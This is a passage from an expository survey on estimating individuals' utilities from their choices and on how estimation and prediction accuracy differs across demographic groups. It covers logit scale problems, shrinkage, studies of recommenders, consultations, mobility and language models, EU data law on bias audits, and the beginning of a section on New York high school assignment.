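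One of these measures can change while another stays about the same. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used ratings that 1,394 people had given to chatbot answers. Some people use only part of a rating scale or give higher scores across the board, so Raj adjusted a model's predictions for each rater. This reduced the typical error by 8.58%, but the share of pairs of answers that the model put in the right order stayed at 68.34%. Stretching or shifting one person's scores rarely changes which of two answers scores higher. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that assuming too low a choice precision, λ, increased the squared error in the estimated rewards, but the behaviour chosen using those rewards was about as good as with the correct λ.

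Equality on any of these measures is not enough, because the city could close a gap by throwing away half of the residents' records, which would help nobody. The city should also check how accurate the estimates are for the worst-served group.

### Short records and narrow options

The simplest reason for a gap is that the city has seen some people make fewer choices. Suppose applicants never make mistakes, their values of v are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so are the chances in the draws they are offered. After n choices between the course and a draw, the range of possible values for v has an average width of

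2 / (n + 2).

The typical range is 0.5 wide after two choices and 0.1 wide after eighteen. If newcomers have two choices on record and residents have eighteen, the range is five times as wide for newcomers.

More choices do not help if they are all alike. Suppose newcomers have only been offered draws with a 30% chance or less. Someone whose v is above 0.3 refuses them all, and after a hundred refusals the city still knows only that v is at least 0.3. If it uses the midpoint of the remaining range, 0.65, it will conclude that these newcomers do not envy a neighbour with a 60% chance. But if their values are spread evenly from 0.3 to 1, 43% of them do. The city could avoid this by offering newcomers the same draws as everyone else.

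Even when groups have the same options and equally long records, accurate estimates may not protect a group whose members have learned to expect little, because the city's estimates would reflect those lowered expectations.

### When some people choose less precisely

Suppose two groups of applicants both value the course at 0.8, and the city offers them a choice between the course and a 30% draw. The course is better by 0.5 for everyone. The first group has a λ of 2 and the second has a λ of 1. Under the logit rule, the shares who take the course are

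1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)) = 73%, and

1 / (1 + exp(−1 × 0.5)) = 62%.

An analyst who assumes that λ is 2 for everyone gets the first group right. For the second group, she looks for the gap at which people with a λ of 2 would take the course 62% of the time, and finds 0.25. This is half the true gap, so she puts v at 0.55 instead of 0.8. In general,

estimated gap = true gap × (true λ / assumed λ).

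A larger sample would only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

The mistake pulls the estimate towards the chance in the draw, so whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the draw the city offered. With an estimate of 0.55, the analyst would wrongly think that the second group envied a neighbour with a 60% chance. If instead these applicants valued the course at 0.2 and the city offered a 70% draw, she would estimate v at 0.45 and miss their envy of a neighbour with a 40% chance.

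Knowing the right λ removes this bias, but the less precise group remains harder to learn about. When the draws have chances close to v, the standard error of the estimate after n choices is about

2 / (λ√n).

With 100 choices from each group, this is 0.1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The city would need 400 choices from the second group to estimate its v as accurately as the first group's.

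Some evidence suggests that groups differ in how consistently they choose. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each about how to divide points between two accounts. One account, picked at random, would pay out, and points were cheaper in one account than in the other. The researchers calculated how much each person's budgets would have to shrink to remove all contradictions from their choices. The average reduction was about 12%. It was 3.3 percentage points higher for people on low incomes than for those on high incomes, 2.6 points higher for people with less education, 2.4 points higher for women than for men, and 5.1 points higher for older people than for younger ones.

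These differences are modest, and people varied a lot within each group. The consistency score is also not an estimate of λ. Someone who put every point in the same account each time would score perfectly, even though this often means buying the more expensive points for no reason. The experiment gives the city a reason to check whether λ differs between groups, but it does not show how large any differences are when people choose between courses and apprenticeships.

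### The scale problem

Choice researchers have known about this difficulty for decades. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out in 1993 that differences between two sets of logit estimates may reflect only a difference in scale, which λ measures. Allison (1999) brought the same problem to sociologists' attention in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*.

Allison's example concerns the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists in American universities. In separate logit models, each additional article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, which seems to show that universities rewarded men more for the same work. But a logit model does not estimate the effect of an article directly. If α is the effect on a scientist's underlying prospects and σ measures the influence of everything the model leaves out, the estimated coefficient is

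β = α / σ.

Women's careers may have varied more for reasons that were not in the data, which would make σ larger and β smaller for them even if α was the same. When Allison allowed σ to differ, the estimate was 26% lower for men than for women, and the remaining differences between the coefficients were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). This does not prove that articles counted equally for men and women. Allison used a reduced set of variables and warned against drawing conclusions about promotion from the example.

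A model in which both α and σ can differ freely between groups has no unique solution. Allison's remedy is to assume that at least one effect is the same in both groups, and to use it to work out the ratio of their σs. The city already has a suitable candidate, because an extra 10 percentage points' chance of an apprenticeship is worth 0.1 to everyone on its scale. If p is the chance in the draw, the log odds of taking the course (the logarithm of the share who take it divided by the share who do not) are

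λ(v − p).

For the less precise group, the log odds are 0.5 with a 30% draw and 0.3 with a 50% draw. They fall by 0.2 when p rises by 0.2, so λ is 1. They would reach zero at p = 0.8, so v is 0.8. For the other group, the log odds are 1.0 and 0.6, so λ is 2 and v is again 0.8. The analyst no longer has to assume a value for λ.

The chances in the draws do need to differ enough, because the city needs more choices when they are close together. With chances of 30% and 50%, the less precise group takes the course 62% and 57% of the time, respectively. The city would need about 830 choices at each chance for this difference to be twice its standard error. With chances of 10% and 90%, it would need about 50 at each.

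The remedy also fails if the groups do not believe the same odds. Suppose a third group has a λ of 2, values the course at only 0.4, and halves every chance the city announces. Its log odds are

2 × (0.4 − p/2) = 1 × (0.8 − p),

which is exactly the same as for people who trust the city, have a λ of 1 and value the course at 0.8. A group that distrusts officials would therefore look both careless and fond of courses.

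Another common approach is to assume that two groups have the same preferences, let the scale λ differ, and test whether the data contradict this assumption. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show that this test can mislead. They simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one sample's choices followed a utility function and the other's were random. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the two samples had the same preferences and differed only in scale, because when λ is close to zero, a group's choices fit almost any preferences, including another group's. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the scale and the rescaled preferences for every group, so that readers can see how little is known about some of them.

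Some models let both λ and people's preferences vary at random from person to person. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these models cannot separate the two kinds of variation, because choices reveal only the product of scale and preference. They attribute any better fit to the models' more flexible distributions. In the city's case, a group with a λ of 1 may be choosing less carefully, or may have half as much at stake in getting an apprenticeship. Which explanation is right matters for adding up people's utilities, but not for checking envy.

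In *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, Kuha and Mills (2017) argue that sociologists worry too much about the scale problem. If a researcher wants to know how often people in each group get promoted or take a course, the logit model describes this correctly whatever the reasons behind it. The problem arises only when the researcher is really interested in an unobserved quantity, and then they recommend measuring that quantity better. Their argument is convincing for many studies of promotion, but they list utilities among the exceptions. A check for envy depends on v, which the city cannot infer from the share of people who take the course. Their advice would be to collect better evidence about v, for example by asking some applicants to choose between the course and draws with varied odds.

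### Priors borrowed from other people

When an applicant has no record, the city's estimate comes entirely from its prior. Suppose the city uses a uniform prior for residents, with a mean v of 0.5. For newcomers it uses the rising prior from the earlier example, with density 2v and a mean of 0.67, perhaps because the newcomers it interviewed in earlier years liked the courses. If a neighbour has a 60% chance of an apprenticeship, the city will treat a resident with no record as envious and a newcomer with no record as content, without knowing what either of them wants. Even if the newcomer prior is correct for newcomers in general, 36% of them have a v below 0.6 and would envy the neighbour.

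The two choices in that example put v between 0.4 and 0.7, which brings the means to 0.55 and 0.56. Both means are now below 0.6, but the probability that the applicant is content is still 33% under one prior and 39% under the other. Newcomers are less likely to have even two choices on record, so which prior is used matters more for them.

Using one prior for everyone avoids this difference in treatment but can create another. The earlier correction for noisy answers, which statisticians call shrinkage, uses this formula:

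estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average, where

ω = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

Here τ is the standard deviation of v across people, s is the typical error in a single observation, and n is the number of observations. Suppose the population average is 0.7, mostly because of residents, τ is 0.1 and s is 0.2. If the city has 16 observations of an applicant whose true v is 0.5, her weight ω is 0.8 and her estimate will be 0.54 on average. If it has only one observation, ω is 0.2 and her estimate will be 0.66 on average. The city would detect her envy of a neighbour who has a 60% chance if it had 16 observations, but would usually miss it if it had one.

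Shrinkage still reduces the average error, which is why statisticians use it. Raj applied it to the chatbot ratings, and it did better than a single adjustment for everyone or a separate adjustment based only on each person's own ratings. But it made the predictions worse for 28.1% of the raters. Raj warns that shrinkage pulls the estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, and recommends auditing minority raters separately if they have fewer ratings and unusual views matter for the decision. With about three ratings per person, shrinkage did worse than the single adjustment, so Raj suggests waiting until each person has at least five.

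The mixture model of Chajewska and Koller partly solves this problem by pulling each person's estimate towards their own cluster instead of the whole population. However, the database may contain too few members of a small minority for the program to find their cluster. Chajewska and Koller also explain how to calculate the uncertainty of each estimate, though they were not sure this was always worth the extra computation. It probably is worth it for fairness, because the city could use the uncertainty to identify which applicants need a wider margin or a further question.

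### One model for everyone

The city could predict each person's v from characteristics such as age or previous work, instead of estimating it from their own choices. A single model fitted to everyone will mostly reflect the largest group. In the simplest case, the model predicts the same v for everyone. Suppose 90% of applicants are residents with v = 0.4 and 10% are newcomers with v = 0.6. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.42, which is wrong by 0.02 for residents and by 0.18 for newcomers. If the city weights the two groups equally, the best prediction is 0.5. It is wrong by 0.1 for both groups, and the average error across all applicants rises from 0.036 to 0.1.

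The city also has to estimate this number from a limited sample. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) analyse how the resulting errors affect two groups that share one linear model. They measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' average squared errors, and let the decision-maker choose how much weight to give each group. They find that sampling error can make the model much worse for one group and better for the other while increasing the overall loss only slightly.

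The example with equal weights shows why. Suppose the sample happens to give 0.52 instead of 0.5:

| Shared estimate | Residents' squared error | Newcomers' squared error | Equally weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.52 | 0.0144 | 0.0064 | 0.0104 |
| Change | +44% | −36% | +4% |

At the best value, a small move in either direction helps one group about as much as it hurts the other, so the weighted average barely changes. The sample could just as easily have given 0.48 and hurt the newcomers. Fallah and colleagues prove, for a simple version of their model, that in large samples each group has close to a 50% chance of ending up better off than the decision-maker intended.

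Both groups use the same model, so a shortage of data about either group makes the model worse for both. Sampling error is still expected to do more harm to the group whose characteristics vary more. Suppose the model predicts v from the distance to the training centre, and sampling error makes it wrong by 0.02 per kilometre. Residents who live within 2 km get errors of at most 0.04, while newcomers who live 10 km away get errors of 0.2. In simulations by Fallah and colleagues with 30 people from each group, sampling error did more harm to the group whose characteristics varied more. With 50 people from one group and 30 from the other, but equal variation, the harm was roughly equal.

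They also work out how to divide a fixed sampling budget between groups. If the city already knows how the characteristics are distributed, it should collect more data from the group with more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied characteristics. If it has to learn the distributions from the same sample, and the relationship between characteristics and utility differs greatly between groups, it should sample the groups more evenly.

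A sampling plan that minimises the total error can still leave one group with a larger error than another. Suppose the city estimates v separately for the two groups, whose λs are 2 and 1. To minimise the sum of their expected squared errors, it should collect twice as many choices from the less precise group as from the other. The less precise group's expected squared error will still be twice the other's. To make the errors equal, the city would have to collect four times as many choices from the less precise group as from the other.

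All the experiments use artificial data, and an extension to logistic regression has the same kinds of uneven effects. These results are about predicting outcomes the researcher can observe, such as whether a borrower repays. The city has a harder problem, because it never observes v directly and may also be wrong about λ.

### Separate models for separate groups

The city could fit a separate model for each group. This would remove the error of 0.18 for newcomers and let the city use the right λ for each group, but it requires enough data. Suppose newcomers' average v differs from residents' by 0.1, and individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging the estimates for n newcomers gives an expected squared error of 0.16/n, while using the residents' average gives 0.01. The newcomers' own average is therefore better only with more than 16 newcomers.

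The main objection to separate models is that they treat people according to their group. Two applicants with identical records could get different places because one arrived in the city recently. Fallah and colleagues note that American law often discourages this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids basing lending decisions on race or sex, and lawyers commonly interpret it as ruling out separate models. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages them in hiring.

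Defenders of separate models can reply that a single model also treats the groups differently, because it interprets newcomers' choices as if residents had made them. This is a good reply when a single model would make a systematic mistake, such as halving everyone's utility gap, but it is weaker when the group label only substitutes for missing information about a person. Someone who has never applied before could reasonably complain if the city assumed she would be content with a course because other newcomers were.

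The case for separate values of λ is therefore stronger than the case for separate priors on v, because a different λ changes how the city interprets the applicant's choices, whereas a different prior can decide her case before she has made any. But a group's λ is still an average, so the city would discount the choices of a careful applicant from a group it considers careless. In the earlier example of the applicant who contradicted herself, raising λ from 10 to 50 raised the probability of envy from 68% to 97%.

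The city can often avoid using group labels by looking for the reason behind a difference. Systems that learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers usually assume one λ for all the feedback, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets λ vary with how reliable each comparison is likely to be. If newcomers choose less precisely because the application form is in their second language, the city could use a lower λ for anyone who completed it in a second language, though translating the form would be better.

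Group labels may also explain very little. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, gender, region and education, explained differences in how people used the rating scale. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in one of the two adjustments. Adjusting for groups would have missed most of the differences between individuals. However, these people were rating chatbots, and tastes in training courses may differ more by group.

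The city would still need to know which group each person belongs to to check whether its estimates are worse for some groups. It can keep this information for audits and leave it out of individual decisions. If an applicant's record is too short to decide her case, asking her one more question is better than using her group's average.

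## Measured differences in accuracy between groups

Several studies have checked whether predictions of people's preferences are more accurate for some groups than for others. Most found gaps, for example by race, education or political views. But the studies tested predictions of what people would choose or say, not estimates of their utilities, so they are only indirect evidence about the city's problem.

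### Film and music recommendations

Much of the early work concerned recommender systems. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) compared groups by signed and absolute errors. For example, if men give a film 4 out of 5 on average and women give it 3, but a system predicts 3.8 for men and 3.2 for women, the errors are the same size, so the absolute gap is zero. The signed gap is 0.4, because the system underestimates men's ratings and overestimates women's. Yao and Huang used ratings by 2,953 MovieLens users in five genres with an imbalance between men and women. Adding a penalty for either gap to a standard prediction method reduced that gap with hardly any increase in the overall error.

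Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared recommendation accuracy across age and gender groups on MovieLens and the music site Last.fm. They hid some of each person's past choices and checked how highly several recommendation methods ranked the hidden items. Accuracy differed by both age and gender, but the largest group did not always get the best recommendations. However, this kind of test counts a film as a bad recommendation if the person never watched it, even if they would have loved it.

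### Votes in public consultations

Online consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh let people vote on proposals written by other participants. Nobody has time to read thousands of proposals, so the platforms predict the missing votes. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of prediction methods on 14 consultations. Three of these, on campus protests, the right to assemble and taxation, included participants' age, gender and politics. The paper compares only groups with at least 25 members.

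Some of the methods closely resemble the logit models described earlier. They give each person and each proposal a list of numbers, combine the two lists into a utility, and convert the utility into a probability that the person supports the proposal. The researchers hid 15% of the votes for testing and compared groups on three measures:

- Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group that the method predicts least well. It gives equal weight to votes for and against.
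- The equalised odds ratio compares how often the method correctly predicts support in each group, and how often it wrongly predicts support. For each rate it divides the lowest group's figure by the highest group's, then takes the smaller result. A ratio of 1 means the groups have equal error rates.
- Consensus distortion looks at each proposal and finds the group whose predicted approval rate is furthest from its actual one. It then averages these differences across proposals.

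Even the method with the lowest distortion averaged 21.7 percentage points of distortion. If 60% of a group supported a proposal, an error of this size could make support look like 38% or 82%. The most accurate method overall ranked sixth on distortion, and differences in accuracy explained only 13% of the variation in distortion between political groups.

A method can also fail seriously even when it is equally accurate for every group. In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, one group supports the first of two proposals and opposes the second, while another group has the opposite views. A method that predicts 50% support for each proposal in both groups is equally inaccurate for both, so there is no accuracy gap, but its predictions show no disagreement between the groups.

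The researchers then varied how many of each person's votes the methods could learn from: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all of them. More votes improved overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, and reduced consensus distortion without removing it. The equalised odds ratio hardly changed. This can happen if error rates fall by the same proportion in every group. Suppose a method wrongly predicts support 40% of the time in one group and 20% in another, and more votes cut these rates to 20% and 10%. Predictions improve for both groups, but the ratio between their error rates is still 0.5.

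Two other measures also stayed about the same: how often a proposal's predicted approval rate was statistically plausible given the votes cast, and whether clusters of like-minded participants remained after the predictions. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that several problems come from the methods, not from a shortage of votes. This seems likely, though the plausibility test assumes that people who voted on a proposal are similar to those who did not. If they differ, an approval rate that looks implausible could be correct.

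Some of the measured distortion may also be noise. Proposals in the consultations on campus protests and the right to assemble averaged about six votes each. If a group has only one hidden vote on a proposal, its measured distortion can only be 0 or 100 points. The tax consultation is more informative, with about 650 votes per proposal.

### Movements in Texas

*Mind the Gaps* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a system that predicts where people will go next. The data came from the phones of about 4.9 million people in Texas between January and mid-April 2021. A prediction counted as correct if the person visited at least one of the system's top 20 suggestions in the following week.

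The data did not include anyone's race, so the researchers estimated it from census figures for the areas where people lived. They did this first with small areas based on ZIP codes, then with counties.

| Group | Accuracy using ZIP code areas | Accuracy using counties |
|---|---|---|
| White | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Hispanic | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| Asian | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| Black | 33.5% | 35.1% |

The measured accuracy gap between White and Black users is 5.5 percentage points with the smaller areas but only 3.2 with counties. The method assumes that the system is equally accurate for every group within an area, so it can detect only differences between areas and misses more of the gap when the areas are larger.

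The true gap in accuracy could be much bigger than the estimated gap. Suppose the city's predictions are right for 90% of residents and 60% of newcomers in every district, but the city knows only the share of newcomers in each district. One district is 80% residents and the other is 80% newcomers, with equal numbers of applicants in each. The city's accuracy is then 84% in the first district and 66% in the second. Using the method of Kumar and colleagues, it would estimate an accuracy of 80.4% for residents and 69.6% for newcomers, a gap of 10.8 points instead of 30.

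More data about a group would not necessarily close the gap. In Dallas and Houston, predictions were often more accurate in the suburbs than in the centre, even though the centre had more data. Kumar and colleagues think this is because people in the centre have more places nearby to choose from.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes an experiment, first published in 2024, that used language models to predict people's policy choices. The models are now several generations old. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The study trained six language models on data from half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, sex, education and political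 orientation.

The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without one. Three were slightly better at predicting younger people's choices. Some models were more accurate for men and others for women.

The reported margins of error are too narrow. The best model's margin is given as 0.14 percentage points, but it should be about 1.3 even if all of the roughly 4,360 test choices were independent. Choices by the same person are unlikely to be independent, so the true margin is probably wider. The accuracy gaps for politics and education appear in all six models, which makes them more believable, but all six were tested on the same small group of people.

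*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a larger study, looked at ratings instead of choices. It compared 23 openly available language models with 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were. It compared the whole distribution of ratings in each group, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. In one example, men and women gave a comment the same average rating, but all four men gave it middling ratings, while two of the four women found it not offensive at all and another found it very offensive.

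The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model's ratings match the group's exactly. When the models had no information about the rater, they matched White people's ratings better than Black people's by an average of 0.089 before training to follow instructions, and by 0.047 after it. The larger gap is equal to moving about a third of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale. The models also matched the ratings of people with a college degree best, but they matched men's and women's ratings almost equally well. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

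Larger groups do not always get better predictions. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate a population's opinions by generating several viewpoints within each demographic group and combining them. Errors were larger for groups with more weight in the combined estimate. The method did not learn from data on people's opinions, which may be why larger groups had no advantage.

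Similar problems could affect reward models, which developers use to predict how much people will approve of a chatbot's answers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One chatbot came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. A reward model that learned only the average preference would therefore misjudge some age groups' preferences, but the study did not measure any reward model's errors.

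Older people in that study were also more likely to call a comparison a tie, with the rate rising from 9.7% among people under 35 to 12.5% among those aged 55 or over. As with differences in λ, the answers alone do not show whether older people choose less precisely or care less about the differences between chatbots.

### Predicted choices and utilities

All of these studies compare predictions with votes, visits, ratings or other recorded choices. None compares estimated utilities for different groups with an independent measure of utility, such as people's answers to standard gambles. The test by Chajewska and colleagues came closer because it used utilities from interviews, but it did not break the results down by group.

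The city can even predict one group's choices more accurately while estimating that group's utilities less accurately. Suppose all applicants have a choice precision of 10. The city offers residents draws whose chances are 0.1 away from their v. It offers newcomers only 10% draws, and every newcomer has a v of at least 0.5. Even if the city knew each resident's v exactly, it could predict only 73% of their choices. It could predict at least 98% of newcomers' choices by assuming they always take the course.

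Newcomers' choices reveal little about their v because their draws have such low chances, even though the city seems to understand newcomers much better. Residents' choices are harder to predict because the chances in their draws are close to their v, but this also makes those choices more informative.

The studies do not link accuracy gaps to violations of a fairness rule such as envy-freeness or PIIF. Kumar and colleagues treat unequal accuracy as unfair in itself and do not use their predictions to allocate anything. The consultation study is closer to a real decision, since a distorted approval rate could lead officials to adopt the wrong proposal, but it did not examine whether this happened. Do and colleagues showed in simulations that poor estimates of users' tastes can create envy, but did not compare demographic groups.

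### Attempts to reduce the gaps

Gudiño-Rosero trained on equal numbers of people from each group for the comparisons in Brazil, but the gaps in accuracy by politics and education remained. The cause may be the text that the language models had learned from earlier. Or conservatives may have disagreed with each other more about these policies, which would make their choices harder to predict from their characteristics.

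Kumar and colleagues instead collected more data from the groups that their system served worst. At each stage, the chance of picking a person from group g was proportional to

1 / [accuracy for g × (number already sampled from g + 1)]^β.

If β is 0, everyone has the same chance of being picked. If β is 1, someone from a group with 40% accuracy and 99 people in the sample is five times as likely to be picked as someone from a group with 50% accuracy and 399 people. At 100, the highest value the researchers tried, almost every new person comes from the group with the smallest product of accuracy and sample size.

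They tested this in one Texas county with two kinds of prediction model. One used a network linking people to the places they visited, and the other was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The table shows accuracy at the end of sampling.

| Group | Network model, β = 0 | Network model, β = 100 | Transformer, β = 0 | Transformer, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6% | 52.3% | 29.9% | 29.7% |
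| Hispanic | 48.8% | 49.3% | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| Asian | 45.0% | 47.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Black | 46.4% | 48.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Everyone | 50.1% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 28.1% |

With the network model, the sum of the accuracy gaps between all pairs of groups fell by 37%. Accuracy for the White group fell by only 0.3 percentage points, barely more than the likely sampling error. With the transformer, the gaps fell by only 8%. In the early stages, when there was less data, targeted sampling slightly reduced overall accuracy.

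These results are encouraging for the city, which could ask more questions of the groups whose utilities it estimates worst. But the racial labels in this experiment were artificial. Kumar and colleagues sorted people into four clusters by their movements, matched the size of each cluster to a racial group's share of the population, and labelled it as that group. The experiment therefore shows that targeted sampling can narrow gaps between people who move around differently, but not that Black or Asian residents got better predictions.

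Telling a language model which group someone belongs to can make its ratings match that group's less closely. When Occhipinti and colleagues did this with models trained to follow instructions, the match improved slightly for White people and men but got worse for Black people, Asian people and women. The effect was strongest for ratings of offensiveness, where the score for Black people fell by 0.074. The table shows why by giving each group's average offensiveness rating relative to everyone's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the models' ratings moved when the prompt named that group.

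| Group | Actual difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black people and produced a difference for women where almost none existed. Models without instruction training did not have this problem, and naming a group improved their match with every group. But their match was worse to begin with, so this is not a good reason to prefer them.

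A city that asked a language model to guess v for "a newcomer" would run the same risk of getting a stereotype. Information about the individual is a better basis for the guess, as it was for Raj's chatbot ratings. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) reports that a person's earlier opinions can improve predictions, though how much depends on the topic.

### Small groups

The groups most at risk of inaccurate estimates are often too small for a reliable test. Suppose the city interviews 25 newcomers and finds that ten envy someone. If its estimates missed five of the ten, the rate of missed envy is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%. To measure the rate to within about 10 percentage points, the city would need around 96 envious newcomers. If 40% of newcomers are envious, it would have to interview about 240.

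Differences in accuracy are harder to measure when people are divided into narrower groups. Occhipinti and colleagues combined at most two characteristics, such as race and gender, because more would have left too few people in each group. Even so, each text had only about six ratings. When they corrected for differences in the number of raters, the gaps between groups became smaller for models without instruction training, though most of these models still matched White people best.

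Looking at the worst-served group adds another bias. Suppose a method is 70% accurate for each of five groups, and each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the five measurements will be about 64% and the highest about 76%, an apparent gap of 12 points when there is none. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the auditor picks out the extremes. It may partly explain why the equalised odds ratio in the consultation study did not improve when the methods had more votes to learn from, since the researchers had no more votes to test them on.

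Petrova and colleagues use shrinkage to handle small samples, which can hide a small group's unusual preferences. The city could instead report the raw figure for each group with its confidence interval, and interview more people from small groups.

### Group labels and proxies

Measuring these gaps requires group labels or proxies for them, and some proxies are poor. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which language models guessed people's race from their social media posts. Only Claude answered often enough to give usable results. It was right 79% of the time, but labeling everyone White would have been equally accurate because 79% of the people were White. It identified 96% of White people correctly but did little better than chance for every other group.

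If the city used labels like these, it would put most members of minorities in the majority group, and the errors in its estimates for them would count towards the majority's average. The city could then find only a small gap even if its estimates for minorities were very bad. Asking people which group they belong to is more accurate, but some will refuse, and those who distrust officials may be both the most likely to refuse and the hardest to estimate utilities for.

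### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. These categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. The restriction also applies to guessing someone's ethnicity from other data.

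The city can compare groups by age, sex, education and length of residence under the GDPR's ordinary rules, because these are not special categories of data. Those rules still require a legal basis and forbid collecting more data than necessary. Checking for gaps between newcomers and residents is therefore easier than checking for them between ethnic groups. Country of birth is a harder case, because it may reveal ethnic origin.

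The EU's AI Act allows some organisations to use special categories of personal data to look for bias. This originally applied only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. According to the regulation's preamble, detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, which ties the new rule to the GDPR's exception. One example in the preamble is a tool for assessing applications for public permits, which could prevent certain groups from accessing public services.

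The new rule applies only when using the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For systems that are not high-risk, and for organisations that only use a high-risk system, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
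- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

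To meet the first condition, the city would have to explain why it could not use census figures for each district. It could cite the Texas study, since figures for whole areas can hide much of a gap. Under the other conditions, the city could not simply hand applicants' ethnicity to an outside researcher, and it might have to collect the data again to find out whether a gap had returned. Because the city must delete the data, the rule also suits occasional audits better than a permanent model that uses each applicant's ethnicity to estimate v.

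The extension to other systems and users does not require anyone to look for bias, but providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assigning people to vocational training institutions, so the city would probably have this duty if it developed its own system for allocating courses. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 changes postponed the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

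The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the standards for pseudonymisation. Member states still had to negotiate the changes with the other EU institutions, so the existing rules continued to apply.

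## Allocation systems that estimate preferences

Economists have estimated people's preferences in real systems that allocate school places, kidneys, public housing and university courses. Most of these studies used the estimates to compare ways of running a system, not to decide what any individual received. The work on courses is closer to what the city is considering, because it uses each student's estimated utilities to decide what that student gets.

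### New York high schools

Until 2003, New York students could apply to five of the city's more than 600 high school programmes. Some students got several offers while about half got none in the first round. Officials eventually placed 37% of students themselves, usually close to home. The city then switched to a system in which students rank up to 12 programmes and receive a single offer.

The new system uses the deferred acceptance algorithm. Each student first applies to her top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. Programmes compare these new applicants with the ones they have kept, and the process repeats until no rejected student has any choices left. Ranking a popular programme first does not reduce a student's chance of getting her second choice, so she has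 no reason to misstate her preferences unless she wants to rank more than 12 programmes.

This makes the lists unusually good evidence. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, used the lists of 69,907 students to estimate how much they valued each programme. In their model, student i's utility for programme j is

u_ij = δ_j + m_ij + ε_ij − d_ij.

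Here δ_j is the programme's general appeal, and m_ij measures how well its characteristics, such as its size and test results, suit the student. The term ε_ij is the rest of her taste for the programme and follows a bell curve, and d_ij is the distance from her home in miles. Each mile lowers utility by 1, so utility is in miles. If a student would travel up to three miles further for one programme than for another, the first is worth three miles more to her.

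The logit rule from earlier treats randomness in people's choices as mistakes, whereas this model treats ε_ij as part of what the student wants. If she ranked a programme highly because she misread the directory, the model would count her mistake as an unusual taste for it.

On average, students gained as much from the switch to the new system as they would have from travelling 10.6 miles less, even though they travelled 0.7 miles further. The gains varied by race and income, largely because under the old system officials had placed students from some groups much more often than students from others.

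| Group | Placed by officials under the old system | Average gain in miles |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 15.5 |
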